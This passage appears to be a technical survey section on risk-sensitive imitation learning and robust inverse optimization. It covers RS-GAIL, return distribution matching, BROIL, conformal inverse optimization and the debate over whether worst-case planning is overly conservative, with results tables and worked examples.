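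The worst outcomes also depend on how the actions combine. Suppose an expert tosses a coin to choose one of two stretches of road and follows closely only on that stretch, at a cost of 1. The expert's total cost is always 1. An imitator who tosses a separate coin for each stretch follows closely as often as the expert on each one, so the average cost is the same. But on the worst quarter of trips, the imitator follows closely on both stretches and the total is 2.

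Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove how large this effect can be. They measure the difference between two sets of frequencies by the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one set into the other. If that distance is at most δ, the CVaR of the agent's cost can still exceed the expert's by δ/α or more. For the worst 5 per cent of outcomes (α = 0.05), δ/α is 20δ.

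Their method, RS-GAIL, looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost whose CVaR is no worse than the expert's. The designer fixes the level α beforehand. Since the cost is unknown, the method considers a whole class of cost functions f:

minimise over π the maximum over f and κ ≥ 0 of

E[C_f(π)] − E[C_f(π_E)] + κ (CVaR[C_f(π)] − CVaR[C_f(π_E)]).

Here C_f(π) is the total cost of the agent's policy under f, and π_E is the expert's policy. The multiplier κ makes the penalty for any excess in the tail arbitrarily large. If the maximum is zero, the agent's average and tail costs are no higher than the expert's under any cost function in the class. In practice, training uses a few values of κ and improves the two networks in small alternating steps, so the final policy may not achieve this.

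RS-GAIL therefore involves both kinds of caution. The CVaR addresses the risk of bad outcomes, although the designer chooses this risk measure rather than inferring the expert's. The maximum over f protects against using the wrong cost function.

Lacotte and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control tasks, to which they added noise because the originals were deterministic. Each algorithm learned from 100 expert demonstrations. The table gives the average cost over the worst 30 per cent of outcomes, where lower is better. RAIL, an earlier method by Santara and others, compares the agent's cost in its worst outcomes with the expert's average cost.

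| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −294 | −109 | −163 | −208 |
| Pendulum | 401 | 1,495 | 1,527 | 1,419 |
| Hopper | −5,590 | −4,913 | −5,141 | −5,202 |
| Walker | −6,440 | −5,341 | −6,012 | −6,111 |

On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, GAIL's average cost was within 37 of the expert's, but its tail cost was worse by 185. RS-GAIL closed about half of that tail gap. No method came close to the expert on Pendulum, and on Hopper and Walker RS-GAIL's margins over RAIL were smaller than the statistical uncertainty. The experts in those last two tasks had learned without noise and without regard to risk, so those tests provide little evidence about imitating a cautious expert.

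Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, object that the average and a single CVaR capture little of an expert's attitude to risk. They add that RS-GAIL's policies do not depend on the past, whereas the expert with the coin has to remember what happened on the first stretch. They propose matching the expert's whole distribution of total reward. If the Wasserstein distance between the agent's distribution and the expert's is at most ε, the averages differ by at most ε and the CVaRs at any level α by at most ε/α.

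One of Lazzati and Metelli's algorithms, RS-BC, copies how often the expert takes each action, given the current state and the reward collected so far. On 50 small random problems with 10,000 demonstrations each, its average error was 0.005. Ordinary behavioural cloning, which uses only the current state, had an error of 0.068, hardly better than its 0.076 with 80 demonstrations. When the expert ignored past rewards, ordinary cloning was slightly better, at 0.003 compared with 0.004. RS-BC requires a known reward. For unknown rewards, Lazzati and Metelli prove that a manageable number of demonstrations is enough if the transition probabilities are known, but they have no practical algorithm.

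An agent trained to match the expert's whole distribution copies reckless behaviour as faithfully as careful behaviour, so a designer who wants the agent to be safer than the expert needs a different objective.

### Balancing the average against the worst rewards

Brown and colleagues do not try to match the expert's attitude to risk. Their method, BROIL, starts from a probability distribution over rewards. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning can supply one by making a reward more probable the better it explains the demonstrations, on the assumption that the expert errs at random. BROIL then finds the policy π that maximises

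λ E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR[ψ(π, R)],

where R is the uncertain reward, λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the user chooses, and ψ measures performance. Because ψ is better when higher, CVaR is here the average over the lowest values.

For the two passengers, the CVaR is the worse of their two costs if the tail covers half the probability or less. The method sets a gap of 0.30 when λ is 1, about 0.35 when λ is 0.8, and 0.40 for any λ below about 0.65.

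The performance measure ψ can be the policy's expected reward or its margin over the expert's expected reward. Both average over what happens in the environment, so a BROIL policy can guard heavily against misjudging the passenger's weights and still take a large risk on whether the leader brakes.

To compute the policy, Brown and colleagues draw a few thousand rewards from the distribution and solve a linear program whose unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state. Solving the program took about two minutes on a laptop for a grid with 3,600 states. Drawing the rewards can take much longer, because Bayesian methods typically solve a new planning problem for every candidate reward.

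In one experiment, a factory had to decide when to replace ageing machine parts. Doing nothing was cheap on average but could be very expensive. With λ at 1, the policy never replaced anything. With λ at 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in those of intermediate age. Intermediate values of λ gave up a little average performance for a much smaller tail of high costs, as in the first half of the move from 0.30 to 0.40.

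A second experiment used a grid of white and red cells. The single demonstration stayed on white cells, which suggested that red was worse but not by how much. From some cells that the demonstration never visited, the shortest way out led through red. Setting λ to 0 put all the weight on the tail, but the cautious choice still depended on the performance measure ψ. When ψ was the margin over the expert, the policy avoided red completely. When ψ was the expected reward, the policy took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might also be costly and a long detour crosses many of them.

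In this experiment, BROIL had better average and tail performance than a worst-case method and a maximum-entropy method. But Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on the same distribution of rewards that BROIL had optimised for, which gave it an advantage. They also state that BROIL does not guarantee safety. Its linear program finds the best policy for the sampled rewards, so the policy may do badly if the true reward is unlike any of them.

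*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts the objective to tasks too large for a linear program by improving a policy in small steps. In a simulated rubbish-collecting task with ambiguous preferences over demonstrations, its method scored 8.4, while a method that optimised the expected reward scored 1.6.

### Calibrating a set from past decisions

A learner without trustworthy probabilities for the possible costs can plan for the worst cost in a set, but somebody has to choose the set's size. *Conformal Inverse Optimization* (Lin, Delage and Chan, 2024) uses past decisions to choose it.

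The leading example is a ride-hailing company that suggests routes to drivers. Each driver picks the route that seems quickest, based on an imperfect impression of the traffic. The company sees the chosen routes but not the drivers' impressions. It wants to suggest routes that are actually quick and also look quick to drivers, who may otherwise ignore them.

The cost of a decision is a weighted sum of known functions, and θ is the list of weights, scaled to length one. The method has five steps:

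1. Divide the past decisions into a training set and a validation set.
2. Use the training set to estimate a single list of weights.
3. For each validation decision, find the θ closest in direction to this estimate that makes the decision optimal, and record the angle between them.
4. Choose the smallest angle a that covers slightly more than a share γ of the validation decisions. With 200 decisions and γ at 0.9, it has to cover 181.
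5. For each new problem, choose the decision that does best under the worst θ within the angle a of the estimate.

If new decisions come from the same population as the old ones, then with probability at least γ the set contains a θ that explains the next person's decision. The set may still exclude the true θ. For example, if every driver underestimates the traffic on the same bridge, the set could explain all their routes but exclude the real travel times.

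Lin and colleagues also bound the loss, which is how much more the recommended decision costs on average than the best one. Under the true costs, the loss is at most

(2 − 2 cos 2a + η + σ) μ₁ + (η + σ) μ₂.

Here η limits how far apart two explanations of the same decision can be, and σ limits the distance between people's average impression and the truth. The factors μ₁ and μ₂ measure how sensitive the costs of the best and the recommended decisions are to changes in θ. The bound on the loss people perceive has a similar form, without σ. Both bounds require a set that explains every future decision, not just 90 per cent of them. Both also weaken as the angle grows towards 90 degrees, so making the set very large to be safe weakens the guarantees.

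A small example, adapted from theirs, shows why a single estimate can fail. A job takes one hour on machine B, ten hours on machine A, or a mixture of the two. An hour on either machine costs 0.71, so using only B is cheapest. But people's impressions of the two prices vary so much that a standard estimate makes one hour on B cost as much as ten on A. A planner that breaks this tie at random overspends by 3.18 on average. Planning for the worst prices within 45 degrees of the estimate removes almost all of this loss, because a plan with many hours on A suffers most if A's price is wrong.

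Lin and colleagues tested the method on two problems, finding a shortest path and packing a knapsack, with simulated decisions by 1,000 people in each. The table gives the reduction in loss compared with planning from a single estimate, for various values of γ.

| Problem | Loss under the true costs | Loss as people perceive it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 20.1 to 30.4% | 15.0 to 23.2% |
| Knapsack | 40.3 to 57.0% | 13.5 to 20.1% |

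Most of the improvement came by the time γ reached 50 per cent. Beyond that, results stayed level or got slightly worse. With only 160 decisions for estimation and calibration together, the method did not help. Each robust decision took about half a second to compute, compared with a hundredth of a second for an ordinary one.

As a Bayesian alternative, *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) infers a distribution over the unknown parameters instead of a single estimate. A planner could use this distribution to build a set of plausible parameter values. The paper offers two explanations of imperfect decisions. People either find the best decision and then deviate from it at random, or correctly optimise a randomly altered objective. Lin and colleagues assume the second explanation.

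### Is worst-case planning too timid?

The usual objection to planning for the worst cost is that some terrible possibility nearly always remains. Brown and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava. They also mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

In the example of the two passengers, such caution can raise the average cost. Suppose that only one passenger in ten is careful. The lowest average cost is then 0.068, at a gap of 0.13. Worst-case planning does not depend on the probabilities, so it still sets a gap of 0.40, where the average cost is 0.110, more than 60 per cent higher. But the gap of 0.13 gives the careful passenger a cost of 0.184.

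CVaR accounts for the probabilities. If the tail is the worst fifth of the probability, the careful passenger makes up only half of it, and the gap with the lowest CVaR is 0.30. This answers the objection when the probabilities are sound.

In their work on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli choose the worst case because they assume there are no such probabilities. If the remaining worst-case loss is too high, they recommend getting more feedback where possible and otherwise accepting a weaker guarantee.

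Another option is to minimise the worst shortfall, which is how far a passenger's cost is above the lowest they could have had, instead of the worst cost. A gap of 0.40 gives both passengers the same cost, but the hurried one has a shortfall of 0.055 and the careful one only 0.021. A gap of 0.33 gives each a shortfall of about 0.034. Using the shortfall prevents a passenger whose cost is high under every plan from dominating the choice.

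Lazzati and Metelli (2025) are closer to the objectors' position. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, they describe worst-case methods as potentially too conservative and generally hard to compute, and instead minimise the average shortfall over the rewards that fit. Because expected reward is linear in the reward function, this amounts to planning for the average of those rewards. With two equally likely passengers, that means planning for weights of (0.5, 0.5), which gives the gap of 0.30.

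An average still needs a prior, and one that looks neutral can be biased. Lazzati and Metelli show that treating every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some expert policies more likely than others before any demonstration is seen. They construct priors without this bias. Their method is a reasonable default when nothing else is known, but a low average shortfall does little to protect the careful passenger.

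A learner can also be cautious only when it needs to be. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) adds a penalty to imitation that is zero while the CVaR of a safety violation stays within its limit. When the penalty is zero, the agent imitates the expert, allowing for uncertainty about the system. If conditions have changed so much that imitation would exceed the limit, the penalty pushes the agent away from the expert's behaviour.

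The expert's own results can make a cautious set smaller. In *The Value of Human Expertise*, Sturt (2026) considers a company that wants to improve the product range in one of its shops. The current range earns $21 per customer. The company has too little data to predict how a new range would sell, but it doubts that any range could earn much more, because the manager knows the customers. Sturt's method removes from the set every possibility under which some range would earn more than a chosen limit.

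For example, suppose that new range A would earn between $16 and $30, depending on local tastes, and that A's and B's earnings always add up to $46. Either new range could earn as little as $16, so a cautious company keeps its current range. But if no range can earn more than $24, A must earn at least $22, which is more than the current range earns.

The belief may be wrong, and few managers could state it as an exact number. Sturt therefore calculates the guarantee for every possible limit and calls the result a *nominal curve*. For range A and a limit of η dollars between 23 and 30, the guarantee is 46 − η. Range A beats the current range if the limit is below $25, but it may earn only $16 if the belief is badly wrong.

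Sturt also proves a limit on how much such a belief can add to the guarantee, provided that finding a policy's worst case is a convex problem. Whatever the local tastes, at least one of A and B earns $23 or more, so the best range does too. Without knowing the tastes, the company can guarantee only $21, so the belief can add at most $2.

In the driving example, this difference is zero if the passenger's weights can lie anywhere between the careful and the hurried ones. The corresponding belief, that no gap costs far less than the passenger's usual one, would rule out the weights that are easiest to satisfy, but not the hardest ones, which are about 0.4 on falling behind and 0.6 on a near-collision. Under those weights, even the best gap costs 0.110, exactly what worst-case planning already guarantees.
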